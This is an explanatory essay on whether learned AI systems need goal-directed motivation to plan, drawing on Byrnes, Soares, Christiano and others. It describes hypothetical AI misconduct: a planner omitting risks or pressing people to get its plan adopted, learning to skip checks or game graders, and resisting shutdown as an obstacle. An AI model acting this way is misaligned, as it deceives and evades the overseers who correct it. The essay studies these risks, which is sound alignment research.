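# Does the ability to make novel plans require goal-directed motivation in learned systems?

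## What does the claim say, and what do planning and motivation mean in it?

AI alignment researchers disagree about whether a machine can make good new plans without wanting anything. Alignment is the study of how to make AI systems act as their builders and users intend. The question concerns learned systems, which get their behaviour mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text, are the best-known kind. Some alignment researchers claim that a learned system cannot find good new plans unless something in it wants to find them. Some of them add that it must also want things to happen in the world. Their critics think a system can have the skill without the wanting.

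Suppose a laboratory asks an AI system to plan a microscope sharper than any in existence. No paper describes such an instrument and no group has tried to build one. Some hours later the system prints forty pages. The key observation, on page two, is that the microscope would be feasible if only its laser were much smaller, and most of the remaining pages deal with how to shrink a laser. The laboratory's engineers check the reasoning and find it sound. (The microscope and the laser come from the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, who used them in *My AGI Threat Model* (2021) to explain how a planner breaks a problem into smaller ones.)

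Byrnes argues in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) that moves picked at random would practically never add up to a working design, so something inside the system must explain how it finds the moves that do. The dispute is about what that explanation must contain.

### The terms

Reasoning back from "sharper microscope" to "smaller laser" is means-end reasoning, which means working out which actions would bring about a given end. Alignment researchers often call this consequentialism, which is confusing because moral philosophers use the word for the theory that the rightness of an act depends on its results. Byrnes uses the word in a non-ethical sense, for a system that effectively has desires about the future and searches for actions that fulfil them. His definition includes desire, whereas the definition of means-end reasoning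 doesn't specify whose end it is or whether anything in the system cares about it.

A plan is novel when it is neither in the training data nor a small variation on one that is. The detour through the laser would qualify if nobody had written it up before, but a published microscope design with a different lens would not. Novelty comes in degrees, and people in this debate do not always have the same degree in mind. Byrnes cares most about the highest degree. In the discussion under the 2026 essay, he imagines millions of LLMs sealed in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks whether they would develop new sciences and technologies comparable to what humanity has built up. One clever microscope falls far short of that, so a system could design it without refuting his main claim.

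To judge that a smaller laser would help, the system must predict what would happen if the laboratory had one. The part that makes this prediction is the world model. It predicts the consequences of good and bad plans alike, but does not rank them. Ranking requires plan evaluation, which is any process that ranks candidate plans, or single steps, by how well they serve an end, whether or not the system cares about that end.

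Learned systems often acquire their rankings through reinforcement learning (RL), which is training that makes behaviour more likely when reward follows it. Reward is a number that the training process assigns, for instance when the engineers approve a plan. A value function is a learned estimate of how much future reward will follow from a state, an action or a thought. A commenter on *My AGI Threat Model* illustrated the difference with a playground slide. If the reward is for being high up, a position near the top of the slide earns a lot of reward at that instant but has low value, because the bottom is a second away. In the microscope example, the reward comes only once, when the engineers approve the plan, but the thought "what if the laser were smaller?" must have high value hours earlier, before anything has gone right.

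The idea that a thought can have a value is central to the dispute. Byrnes, replying to another commenter on the 2021 essay, treats "deciding to think a certain thought" as the same thing as deciding to take an action. In both cases, the system has many options and favours some of them because of what it has learned from past successes. A motivation to plan well is therefore a learned tendency to favour thoughts that lead to good plans, and it steers what the system thinks about next. "Motivation" here does not imply feeling.

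An outcome goal is a disposition to bring about some state of the world, rather than to produce a good answer. The reference entry on goal-directedness at LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate takes place, defines a goal as a world-state that an agent tries to achieve. It adds that a system can act as if it had a goal without representing one internally. For example, a simple learned rule that maps situations directly to actions may still repeatedly push its surroundings into the same state.

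In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute uses "wanting" "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that a system keeps steering back towards a target whatever obstacles appear. A chess program wants checkmate in this sense because it keeps working towards it however its opponent moves. Soares makes no claim about whether anything inside the program resembles human desire.

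Goal-directedness can also mean how fully a system uses its abilities in pursuit of a goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues use this sense in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). Most of the models they tested could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements reasonably well when that was the whole task, but did much worse when it was part of a larger task. A system may therefore make a bad plan even when it is able to make a better one.

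Two stages in the training of current LLMs are relevant to the claim. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in existing text, most of it written by people, and does not reward the model for producing plans that work. A model trained on many engineers' notebooks learns to predict what an engineer would probably write next. In the later stage, RL on reasoning, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer, and training reinforces those steps according to the result or to a grade on each step. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a mathematics problem, where a trainer can check only the final answer or every calculation leading to it.

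There is no answer key for the microscope design, so trainers would have to build the microscope, simulate it, or grade the written design itself. Byrnes discusses a similar case in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, a request to make automobile LiDAR (laser ranging) cheaper. In the scheme he examines, people periodically audit a random printout of the system's reasoning, and how much they like it becomes the training signal.

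### Three versions of the claim

Even people who accept a link between planning and wanting find it hard to say exactly what it is. Byrnes, in a later review of Soares's essay, called its main insight important and obvious, but complained that the essay was "not crisp about what it's arguing for and against". People make at least three different claims about the link.

The weakest version, the evaluation claim, is that good novel plans require plan evaluation. This is close to undeniable. The system printed forty good pages out of all those it could have printed, so something must have sorted the good from the bad. The claim doesn't specify where the sorting happens. It might happen inside the system while it works, or outside it, if engineers throw away all but one of a thousand drafts. It might also have happened long before, in the minds of the people who wrote the training text.

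According to the motivation claim, making good novel plans requires a motivation to plan well. A system can evaluate plans without having this motivation. For example, a program might assemble designs from a catalogue of parts and procedures, run each one through an optics simulator, rank the results by predicted sharpness and print the best. This program evaluates plans, but a design's poor score doesn't affect which design it assembles next, and the program never learns which approaches tend to work. If it could come up with the laser plan, the motivation claim would be false.

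Search algorithms such as A*, a standard method for finding the shortest route through a network, fall between the two. A* uses its scores to decide which branch to explore next, but a programmer supplied the scoring rule. Byrnes jokes in the 2026 essay that A* seems "maniacally obsessed with graph traversal". If every steered search counts as motivated, the motivation claim adds little to the evaluation claim. Reserving "motivation" for learned dispositions keeps the two claims distinct but classifies A* as unmotivated.

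The claim that a system that makes good novel plans must have outcome goals is the strongest of the three. Suppose RL on reasoning has given the microscope planner some excellent habits. It checks power budgets early, drops any step that depends on a material nobody can make, and returns to the laser whenever another approach stalls. By any reasonable standard, it is motivated to plan well. But it stops once it has printed its forty-page plan. If the laboratory's director then shelves the plan, nothing the system does tends to get it reconsidered.

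A planner that had an outcome goal, such as getting the microscope built, would behave differently once the pages were in the drawer. Given access to e-mail, it might press the director or approach another laboratory. If it had foreseen the drawer, it might have made the plan harder to refuse, perhaps by leaving out a risk. The two planners could then be hard to tell apart from their plans alone, because a plan written to persuade can look just like a plan written to be good.

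These claims do not imply that anything with wants can plan. A thermostat holds a room at twenty degrees against open windows and cold nights, so it wants something in a thin, behaviourist sense, but it cannot plan. Soares is also writing about systems that both make plans and carry them out in a world that keeps interfering. The microscope planner hands its plan to engineers, who deal with the late deliveries and cracked lenses themselves. An argument that the whole project needs something to keep steering towards the target therefore does not yet show that the planner must do the steering.

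### Three senses of "requires"

"Requires" can mean logical necessity, so that no conceivable system could have the ability without the motivation. One coherent description of an exception would then refute the claim. The catalogue program is such an exception to the motivation claim, since with a good enough simulator and unlimited time it would work through every design the catalogue allows, including the good one. Soares comes close to the logical sense when he says that imagining success at long tasks without wanting is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". An extreme surprise is a much weaker claim than a contradiction. The claim of contradiction rests largely on his definition, since by wanting a target he means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, and he calls the point almost tautological.

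Real systems, however, have limited time. If designing the microscope involves twenty decisions with ten options each, there are 10²⁰ possible designs, and a program that tested a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. So the claim that planning requires motivation could be false as a matter of logic but still true of any practical method. Byrnes makes the practical claim. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he says that only two explanations of impressive feats "work in practice", consequentialism and learning to imitate humans. He thinks imitation will not take a system far beyond what people have already written. A thought experiment about infinite computers doesn't refute this position, but a working planner that lacked the motivation and was built with realistic resources would be strong evidence against it.

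On the loosest reading, "requires" means that present training methods usually produce motivated systems when they produce good planners, though other methods might not. Evidence for this reading has to come from examining trained systems, and it may no longer apply if training methods change.

Byrnes moves between the practical reading and the loose one in *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (2026), where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. He grants that a system trained by RL might turn out not to want anything. He also says that solving hard problems requires goal-directed, foresighted planning, citing the moon landing, and predicts that developers will keep working until their systems acquire long-term goals. These statements are compatible because the first is about what a given training run may produce and the second is about what hard tasks require.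 But evidence for a claim in one sense can give almost no support for it in another. If current reasoning models turn out to have learned habits that favour good lines of thought, that would support the motivation claim as a tendency but would barely help settle whether planners must, in practice, have outcome goals.

### What depends on the answer, and who disagrees

One long-standing hope for safe AI is a machine that makes plans and leaves people to carry them out. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen traces the name for such a machine, "tool AI", to Holden Karnofsky, who apparently introduced it in July 2011 while discussing a conversation with Jaan Tallinn. If the outcome-goal claim holds, at least in practice, nobody can build a capable planner that has no aims of its own. Any system able to design the microscope would also be pursuing some aim, and its developers would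 need to know what it was. If only the evaluation claim holds, a planner without aims of its own may be possible. If the motivation claim is true, much depends on whether the system's disposition to find good plans stays limited to planning.

Byrnes, a physicist by training and a research fellow at Astera, defends the motivation claim as a statement about what works in practice. He defends the outcome-goal claim in the same sense, but only for systems meant to go far beyond human knowledge. He largely exempts current LLMs, for the reason he gives in the title of another essay, *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026). Soares holds that success at long tasks and wanting in the behaviourist sense are more or less the same thing. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, holds that a system can be good at achieving whatever goal it is given without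 having goals of its own. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, expects AI systems to manage long tasks without acquiring general goals that persist from one situation to the next.

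## Why might finding a new plan require wanting to find one?

The fullest case for the motivation claim comes from Byrnes, who makes it in pieces, across essays on AI design and on the brain. Together the pieces form an argument with five steps:

1. Thinking is a series of choices. At any moment a system could think many different thoughts, and it thinks one of them.
2. On a hard problem, almost all of the available thoughts lead nowhere.
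3. So a system that solves hard problems must contain something that favours the useful thoughts.
4. When the problem is new, nobody can have listed the useful thoughts in advance, so the system must learn from what has worked.
5. A learned preference for some thoughts over others, which settles what the system thinks next, is a motivation.

Byrnes argues that having a thought involves a choice, though it may not feel like one. On this view, the senses and the world model rule out most thoughts at any given moment (nobody can see a cat on an empty desk by deciding to) but leave many open. A person at that desk could recall a holiday, go back to a tax return or get up for coffee. If choosing among these required an earlier thought, choosing that thought would require another, and so on without end. Byrnes avoids this regress by proposing a selection mechanism that is not itself a thought.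 When a thought comes up, the brain marks it as good or bad. If the mark is bad, the brain discards the thought and another can come up.

### How much guidance a search needs

The 10²⁰ possible microscope designs were far too many to test blindly. A smaller example shows how much guidance a planner needs. Suppose a plan has ten steps with 20 options each, and exactly one complete plan works. The planner has to find it among 20¹⁰, or about 10¹³, complete plans.

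One remedy is to score plans before they are complete. The program scores all 20 opening steps and keeps the best three. It extends each of those by 20 options, scores the 60 results, keeps the best three again, and repeats this until the plans are complete. That takes 20 + 9 × 60 = 560 evaluations, but it finds the good plan only if the beginnings of that plan score in the top three every time. All of the saving comes from the information in the scores. If they were pure noise, the good plan would survive with probability 3/20 × (3/60)⁹ = 3/20¹⁰, the same as the chance of finding it with three blind guesses.

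Better suggestions also help. A proposer that picks the right option half the time needs an average of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 samples to get all ten steps right, plus some test that recognises the good plan. A proposer that is right a quarter of the time needs about a million samples. If the plan has thirty steps instead of ten, even the proposer that is right half the time needs about a billion. With feedback after every step, that same proposer needs only about two tries per step, or 20 for the ten-step plan.

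A planner with realistic resources needs guidance, and even a moderate amount helps a lot. But the arithmetic doesn't show that this guidance has to be a motivation. A programmer could have written the scoring rule, as with A*, or the proposer could have learned its habits by copying human engineers, without any plan of its own ever having succeeded or failed. To argue that motivation is necessary, Byrnes has to explain why guidance from such sources would stop being enough, and the reason he gives is novelty.

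### Learning which thoughts pay off

In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), Byrnes recalls thinking two years earlier that it might be possible to build a safe AGI that learned only by predicting data and correcting its predictions. He gave up on the idea because he came to believe that such a system would not be capable enough, and he cites an argument for this that he had published shortly before.

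In that argument, Byrnes distinguishes two ways of answering a question. Sometimes the answer just comes to mind, which requires no reward. Byrnes thought that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, answered questions this way. Harder questions require strategies for directing one's own thinking, such as breaking the problem into parts, brainstorming, and giving up on dead ends. He compares this to trying to win a video game. In both cases, each move changes which moves are available later, so the possibilities multiply. There are often early hints about whether a move was wise, but no certainty until the end. He concludes that the only reliable way to succeed at either is reinforcement learning, which means trying things repeatedly and learning from experience which ones work.

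The comparison is plausible but not proof, and Byrnes was tentative about it. He mentioned that someone had recently tried to talk him back into pure supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) and had left him mostly confused. *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* also acknowledges that advocates of "microscope AI" disagree with him. They propose to train a predictor and then study its insides for knowledge, without ever letting it act. One commenter replied that these advocates don't expect to reach AGI this way, but hope to solve people's problems without building an agent. The argument also has a gap. A video game player has to learn from its own attempts because nobody has written down the winning moves, but people have written a great deal about how to break problems down and when to give up, and a text predictor might learn those strategies from that writing.

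*My AGI Threat Model* by Byrnes gives a better reason, based on ideas the system did not have when its training began. Suppose an AI system already in use learns from a conversation that it can try differentiating both sides of an equation. To use the idea well, the system has to learn when the idea helps. Differentiating works if the integral of an unknown function f from 0 to x equals x² for every x, because it gives the solution f(x) = 2x. But applied to x² = 4, it gives 2x = 0, which is wrong. Byrnes argues that the system must therefore be able to assign a value to the new idea and keep adjusting that value for different contexts as results come in. A programmer could not have set the value in advance, because the idea was not yet in the system.

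Byrnes says that once the planner notices that a smaller laser would make a better microscope possible, something must also raise the value of "inventing a smaller laser." Otherwise, the system would have no reason to spend the next thirty pages on lasers.

A critic could fairly point out that the system need not learn the laser's value, because it could predict what a smaller laser would do for the microscope whenever the question came up. A single prediction is enough in that case, but "differentiate both sides" is harder to evaluate. It is often impossible to tell whether a mathematical trick will help without following it several steps further, and each step opens up more options. Looking ahead to value every thought would bring back the explosion of possibilities that guidance was meant to prevent. A learned value reduces the need for this search by summarizing how similar thoughts turned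 out before. Byrnes's argument about new ideas is therefore mainly about how much computation is needed to find them, and it supports the practical reading of "requires" rather than the logical one.

### The 2021 architecture

The design in *My AGI Threat Model* has three learned parts, all of which go on learning after people start to use the system:

- The world model learns only from the errors in its predictions.
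- The planner comes up with things to do and things to think.
- The value function takes the world model's own learned concepts as its inputs, so it can rate anything the system is able to conceive of, from a microscope to a trick in calculus.

Developers write a fourth part, which calculates the reward. Byrnes expects them to start with something simple, such as rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. The value function learns from the rewards through a version of temporal-difference learning, a standard method that passes value back from a rewarding event to whatever came before it.

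Value and reward can differ a great deal in this design. A person can like the idea that the universe is infinite, although nothing in the brain's reward circuitry evaluates cosmology. Conversely, a pattern of sounds that someone has never heard or imagined might be rewarding, but they cannot like it or plan to hear it until they come across it. For Byrnes, wanting always attaches to concepts, and these can include ways of thinking. "Break the problem into parts" is a concept in the world model, just as "football" is, and it can acquire value by the same process.

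He adds that the brain does not seem to have a built-in distinction between valuing something as a means and valuing it as an end. If an artificial value function worked the same way, a system that learned to value smaller lasers for the sake of a microscope might keep valuing them after the microscope was finished.

In Byrnes's version of the motivation claim, only the part of a planner that chooses actions and thoughts needs motivation, and the world model, which makes predictions, should have none. *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021) illustrates this with a man called Ned, redesigned so that every bad experience adjusts his whole brain to make that experience less likely in future. While camping in the Australian outback, Ned wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. He becomes less keen on camping in the outback, which is sensible. But he also becomes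 less likely to open his eyes when something scuttles, and his visual system becomes less likely to classify a moving black shape as a spider. Reward is therefore a good way to train decisions but a terrible way to train perception.

Byrnes describes the resulting system as "obviously goal-directed by design", so it illustrates a motivated planner but isn't evidence that an unmotivated one would fail. He gives two main reasons for expecting AGI to look like this. The first is that the design extends existing research, such as DeepMind's MuZero, which learned to play games by planning with a model it had also learned. The second is that he thinks human intelligence works in roughly this way, which would mean that this approach is known to work, while any other is less certain. Both are reasons to think that a motivated planner can be built, but the motivation claim is that only a motivated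 planner would succeed.

The picture of the brain has some outside support. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution gave the brain many specialised training signals, praises Byrnes's division of the brain into a "learning subsystem" and a "steering subsystem". The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of evolved circuits that supply the rewards. Byrnes himself says that his account of motivation is what he currently believes and not a consensus among neuroscientists. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2026), he describes the brain as running a variation on model-based RL that nobody has yet invented. (Model-based RL combines learning from reward with planning that uses a world model.)

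### A plan to eat cake

Byrnes's series on brain-like AGI, which he revised in January 2026, follows one human plan from its origin to its execution. Two years before the story begins, he eats a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake. If asked, he would have said he expected to like it, but his body had prepared only for something mildly pleasant, and the cake tastes much better than that. The steering subsystem detects the mismatch and sends out a correction. From then on, the thought of himself eating prinsesstårta has a strong positive charge, which Byrnes calls valence.

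Byrnes explains how enjoying one slice of cake could later lead him to phone a bakery. He describes a series of thoughts about the cake, each more "real" than the one before: idly musing about it, forming a possible plan to get some, deciding to go ahead, and finally lifting the fork. Each step feels a little better than the last, so a thought that moves closer to eating the cake tends to replace the one before it. Slipping back from a decision to musing feels worse, so that thought tends to fade. Repeated many times, this small bias takes him from daydreaming about cake to calling the bakery.

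Temporal-difference learning can produce such a ladder. In its textbook form, each time one thought follows another, the value V of the earlier one changes by the rule

V(earlier) ← V(earlier) + α [r + V(later) − V(earlier)]

where r is any reward received on the way and α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the speed of learning. With invented numbers, suppose that eating the cake is worth 10, that a definite plan to get cake succeeds eight times in ten, and that musing about cake turns into a definite plan half the time and otherwise comes to nothing. The value of the plan then settles around 8 and the value of musing around 4. Nobody had to specify that plans are better than musings. The learning rule picked it up from what tended to follow what.

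Byrnes thinks that people learn this general pattern very early in life, for goals of all kinds. When prinsesstårta becomes attractive, the whole series of thoughts leading to it becomes attractive at once, including untried plans. This matters for the motivation claim because a value function that could favour a plan only after that plan had succeeded would not help with novel ones. The explanation is still incomplete, since Byrnes says he has no rigorous model of this step and relies partly on intuition.

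*Social agency* (2026) rejects the view that human planning develops from simple reflexes, which grow into rules of thumb and then into a general ability to plan. It uses the cake story as an example of this view, though it only guesses that Byrnes holds it. If the paper is right, the cake story could still be a good account of how a plan becomes attractive to someone who already knows how to plan, but it would be a poor account of how anyone acquired that ability. That would weaken one step in Byrnes's argument, the claim that a system must learn useful thinking from its own successes.

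The example is also limited as support for the motivation claim because it leaves open whether the wanted result must be something in the outside world. The mechanism explains how wanting a result can turn into wanting to think in ways that lead to it. In this story, Byrnes wants cake rather than to plan well, and the planning thoughts are attractive because they lead to cake. In a system rewarded only for correct answers in mathematics, the thought "differentiate both sides" would become attractive in the same way, because it leads to correct answers, and no state of the outside world need be involved.

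### Why not just daydream?

It is not obvious why a system that favours appealing thoughts would ever plan. Eli Tyre, a reader of the series, raised this problem about the cake example. Vividly imagining a mouthful of prinsesstårta surely brings the idea of eating it to mind more strongly than looking up a cash machine on a map does. Yet looking up the cash machine may be what leads to cake, because the money can buy eggs and milk to bake one. If a thought's appeal depended on how strongly it called up the cake, the brain would always choose the fantasy.

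Byrnes conceded part of the point and rewrote the passage in January 2026, dropping a specific account of what makes one thought more "real" than another. He replies that the cortex must contain signals that distinguish workable plans from fantasies, since people can tell whether they are planning or fantasizing. Those signals help predict whether good things will follow, so the learning process comes to rely on them early in life. Because fantasies sometimes turn into plans, they end up with some value, but less than plans have, like the 4 and the 8 in the invented numbers above.

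Another reader asked why thoughts stay on one subject, since someone thinking about cake could switch to thinking about lying under a weighted blanket, then to something else pleasant, and never get anything done. Byrnes answered that people sometimes do switch to the blanket, depending on whether they are hungry or tired. But he thinks the pleasure comes mostly at the moment of getting under the blanket and the mind then wanders, so pleasant thoughts seldom hold a person's attention for long.

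These replies are reasonable as descriptions of people, who both daydream and make plans, but they explain less about how a machine would do both. That people can tell plans from fantasies shows that the brain contains the necessary signal. Byrnes declines to say what the signal is, and a designer would have to ensure that an artificial system had one too. Byrnes also notes that imagining something good can itself trigger a reward in the brain, which helps to sustain daydreaming. A machine may avoid this problem if it is rewarded only when its final answer is correct. If its trainers also grade each step of its reasoning, however, a step can be rewarded merely for looking good to the grader.

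The opposite problem is unpleasant thinking. In *Reward Is Not Enough*, Byrnes imagines designing the brain of a bird that must learn to sing. Rewarding the bird for singing well teaches it to produce better notes, but it also makes practice least rewarding for the birds that need it most. Rewarding improvement doesn't solve this, since a bird that improves slowly would give up. Byrnes's solution, which he says evolution also found, is to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. The part that controls the notes gets more reward when the song sounds better, while the part that decides how to spend the day gets more reward for practicing when the song sounds worse. A planner faces the same conflict between producing good steps and continuing to work on a problem when it is doing badly. The motivation claim treats the motivation to plan well as a single motivation, but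 it may therefore have to be at least two, with different rewards.

Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* that humans have not fully solved the problem of unpleasant thoughts. He starts from a case much like Ned's. Seeing a lion ruins a person's day, so a visual system that learned from reward would learn not to see lions. Evolution has mostly kept reward from training vision for that reason. But when a yellowish blob that might be a lion appears at the edge of someone's view, turning to look is an action, and reward does train actions, even those meant to find out what is true. Most people would turn their heads, yet many of them put off opening their accounts when they suspect that they are behind on their taxes.

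Alexander speculates that the brain handles novel and abstract subjects, such as taxes and politics, partly in circuits that reward can train. If reward had complete control, people could convince themselves that their taxes were done and go on believing it even after a letter from the tax office. People can still learn not to check if reward has only a small amount of control. On this account, motivated reasoning happens when reward influences which facts people look up and how much attention they give each one.

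If Alexander is right, the human habit of avoiding unwelcome thoughts is some evidence for the first step of Byrnes's argument, since it would mean that reward shapes which thoughts people have. The habit also shows that a motivation learned this way can make planning worse. Suppose the microscope planner usually has to scrap a promising design after checking the power budget, and scrapped designs earn no reward. It could learn to skip the check. Training would correct this if the reward depended on building the microscope and switching it on, because designs that drew too much power would fail, but not if the reward came from engineers who approved whatever read well.

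## Does success at long tasks imply wanting outcomes?

Byrnes asks what could guide a planner's thoughts towards a good plan. Soares looks only at what a system gets done, and draws the stronger conclusion that a system that can finish long tasks wants outcomes in the world. He published *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* in November 2023 to answer people who said that LLMs had turned out not to want much and asked when the researchers who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds. Soares replied that LLMs were also bad at long tasks, such as new kinds of large engineering project or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing. He thought the two were related, and expected systems to start showing wants as they got better at such tasks.

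### Why long projects need steering

Long projects go wrong in ways that nobody foresaw, so finishing one can depend mostly on how the team responds to surprises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the laboratory builds its microscope in 100 stages, each with a 5% chance of a surprise that would wreck the original plan. A team that never changes the plan has a 0.95¹⁰⁰ chance of finishing, or about 0.6%. If the team can work around nine out of ten surprises, the risk at each stage falls to 0.5% and the chance of finishing rises to about 61%.

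The responses also have to serve the same end. A team that reacted to a cracked lens by taking up telescope design might be resourceful, but it would never finish the microscope. Soares concludes that a system which succeeds at long tasks is probably a "robust generalist wrench-remover" that keeps turning back towards its target, and this turning back is all he means by wanting. He borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

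Soares had argued elsewhere that a planner could not avoid all this by working out its responses in advance, and a reader quoted his argument in the discussion under the essay. For a programme of 20 biology experiments with five possible results each, a plan that covered every sequence of results would need 5²⁰ branches, or about 95 trillion, whereas a scientist who waits for each result has to think about only 20 of them. Some results also force the scientist to rethink the subject, and an advance plan would have to include that rethinking even for results that never occur. Soares therefore expects that a machine that only answers questions will fail at such a project, recommend running some other reasoner as the work proceeds, or need a constant supply of new observations. In the last case, he thinks, calling it a mere question-answerer is falsely reassuring.

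This is a good argument against a fixed plan for a whole project, but it is weaker for design work. One commenter was inclined to accept the link for tasks that involve reacting to surprises but doubted it for design tasks. The microscope planner also meets obstacles, but it meets them in its own reasoning. For example, it may find that an approach to shrinking the laser exceeds the power budget. To get past such obstacles, it has to keep working towards a good design, which takes something like a motivation to plan well but doesn't require an outcome goal.

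### Wants that differ from the training target

Soares separately claims, with what he says is even less argument, that training a system to achieve something need not make it want that thing. His example is human evolution. Early humans wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and in the ancestral environment those wants happened to spread their genes. Aliens watching them might have concluded that they wanted to pass on as many of their genes as possible, but humans later invented birth control. Soares expects an AI system's wants to be a similar mix of things that correlated with its training target.

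He concludes from these two claims that if a system became very good at removing obstacles and wanted something its developers did not intend, it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

The human example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but a single case is little evidence of how often to expect one. Nobody was checking what early humans wanted, whereas AI developers can try a model in new situations and retrain it if they dislike what it does, although they can only test the situations they think of.

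In his review of the essay, Byrnes describes three ways people might avoid disaster. A system that wants a distant outcome might also want to act with integrity, and that desire might win whenever the two conflicted. Its desire for the outcome might be built so that betraying its operators never looked attractive, even in unfamiliar circumstances. Or people might stay in the loop and never build machines that pursue distant goals on their own. Byrnes sees plenty of difficulties with each, but he argues that a system that wants a distant outcome won't necessarily resist shutdown.

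### What the critics dispute

Christiano replies that if a machine can reliably pick out the action likely to produce the most of some quantity X, it is still unclear whether the machine wants X. He would test this by asking it which action would produce the most of a different quantity, Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

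In the microscope example, the laboratory might tell the planner each morning what went wrong the day before and ask what to do next. Together they would keep working towards a microscope despite cracked lenses and late deliveries. But if the director asked about a telescope one morning, the planner would help with that, and nothing in it would push the work back towards the microscope.

Christiano agrees that language-model agents, which are LLMs connected to tools and prompted repeatedly by a program, already find ways around obstacles when someone asks them to. He denies that this is the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. If a prompt determines what the system pursues, people can change that by changing the prompt, whereas the usual arguments about AI risk assume that people can't control or test what the system wants. He accuses Soares of establishing the harmless kind of wanting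 and then drawing conclusions that require the dangerous kind.

Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, accepted most of these facts but still defended Soares. He would consider a system very safe if it wanted whatever its user told it to want and people could read its reasoning, but he would still say that it wants things. He thought people should settle whether success at long tasks goes with wanting before asking how visible and controllable the wants will be. He also agreed that the LLMs of the time had no preferences about their own training objective, and none that stayed coherent over time, unless a prompt or a surrounding program supplied them. Christiano and Kokotajlo therefore largely agreed about how the systems of 2023 behaved but disagreed about whether to call that behaviour wanting.

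They disagreed more about what more capable systems would be like, and why. Christiano also expects such systems to be more likely to want things, but he thinks they would most likely want reward, or something that regularly accompanied reward in training. He thinks the tendency to want things grows with general competence and has no special connection with long tasks. If he is right, a model trained hard on many short tasks could acquire dangerous wants, while a model that helped with a ten-year project one question at a time might acquire none. He also thought that researchers who had expected agents should already have changed their minds somewhat, because LLMs were getting better at long tasks without showing worrying wants.

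Another commenter gave an example of a system pursuing an aim that its parts lack. Suppose developers want an AI to work towards objectives six months away. A person reviews an hour of its work at a time and rates how well each action seems to serve the objective, and training reinforces highly rated actions. If the AI comes to want anything, it will probably want to take actions that the reviewer rates highly. The commenter said that corporations achieve long-run goals in much the same way, through employees who need not care about those goals.

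Someone objected that corporations are full of wanting, since employees want to please their bosses, who want to please their own. The commenter agreed but answered that these wants may all be short-range, and that their time horizon matters a great deal for how dangerous they are. That seems right, although in most companies somebody near the top does hold the long-run aim. The corporation therefore shows that the people doing the skilled work need not hold that aim, and the same could be true of a planner in a laboratory whose director holds it. Early humans, an example from Soares's own essay, are a purer case because they spread their genes over thousands of generations without any of them trying to.

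The commenter conceded that hourly ratings would often differ from what was best for the six-month goal, so a system trained on them might do worse than one trained on final results. Experiments would be needed to measure how much worse. The commenter also warned that the reassuring features of LLM agents could disappear if the agents began to get most of their power from RL instead of from imitating people or from programs designed by engineers. Developers have since added RL on reasoning, though researchers dispute how much of current models' ability comes from it.

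### How much of the claim is true by definition

It is easy to see why Soares finds the connection almost tautological when his definitions stand next to each other:

1. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles.
2. A long task is one in which bringing about the outcome means getting past many unforeseen obstacles.
3. So a system that reliably succeeds at long tasks wants their outcomes.

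No experiment could refute this, because it follows from the definitions, but it can still be worth pointing out. Byrnes thinks the essay's main insight is that two groups are describing the same fact. Investors complain that no AI can found and run a company as well as Jeff Bezos, while people worried about AI risk are relieved that LLMs don't work hard at distant goals of their own accord. An AI that satisfied the investors would remove that reason for relief.

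However, the definitions leave several questions open, including which system has the want. A commenter compared an LLM to a calculator, which is a tool even when it is part of a larger machine that pursues some end. Similarly, an LLM and the program that keeps prompting it may together steer towards a microscope, although the LLM would not do so in a different program. Soares's definition fits the combination, but a developer reusing the LLM for another job needs to know whether it will still steer towards the old target.

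Another commenter observed that a system able to explain how to solve a problem does not necessarily solve it when the problem interferes with the explaining. The microscope planner might give excellent advice on restoring a failed power supply, yet do nothing to stop someone from switching off its own. An experimenter could test for this indifference, and finding it would count against Soares's prediction about shutdown.

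A defender of Soares replied that his critics had changed the subject. They had shown that a system can plan for an outcome without wanting that outcome, which Soares accepts, but not that it can plan while wanting nothing at all. A person who works out how to destroy the world in order to answer a question still has some reason for answering. This reply is fair, but it gives up much of what made the original claim worrying. If the only thing a planner must want is to answer well, then a motivation to plan well satisfies the requirement, and outcome goals are optional. (The same defender thought that a system able to answer sufficiently hard and varied questions would probably have other goals too, but that is a prediction about training and does not follow from the definition.)

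Apart from the definitional part of his claim, Soares is predicting how systems that succeed at long tasks will behave. He expects them to carry targets from one situation to the next, and he expects those targets to differ from what the developers intended. He also expects the systems to treat their operators' interference as an obstacle. These predictions could all be false even if AI systems became excellent at long tasks.

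### The version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Learning to Want*, a page of the book's online companion, makes a more cautious claim than the essay did, that building AIs capable of sufficiently impressive things will tend to make them want things. It keeps the essay's behavioural definition of wanting.

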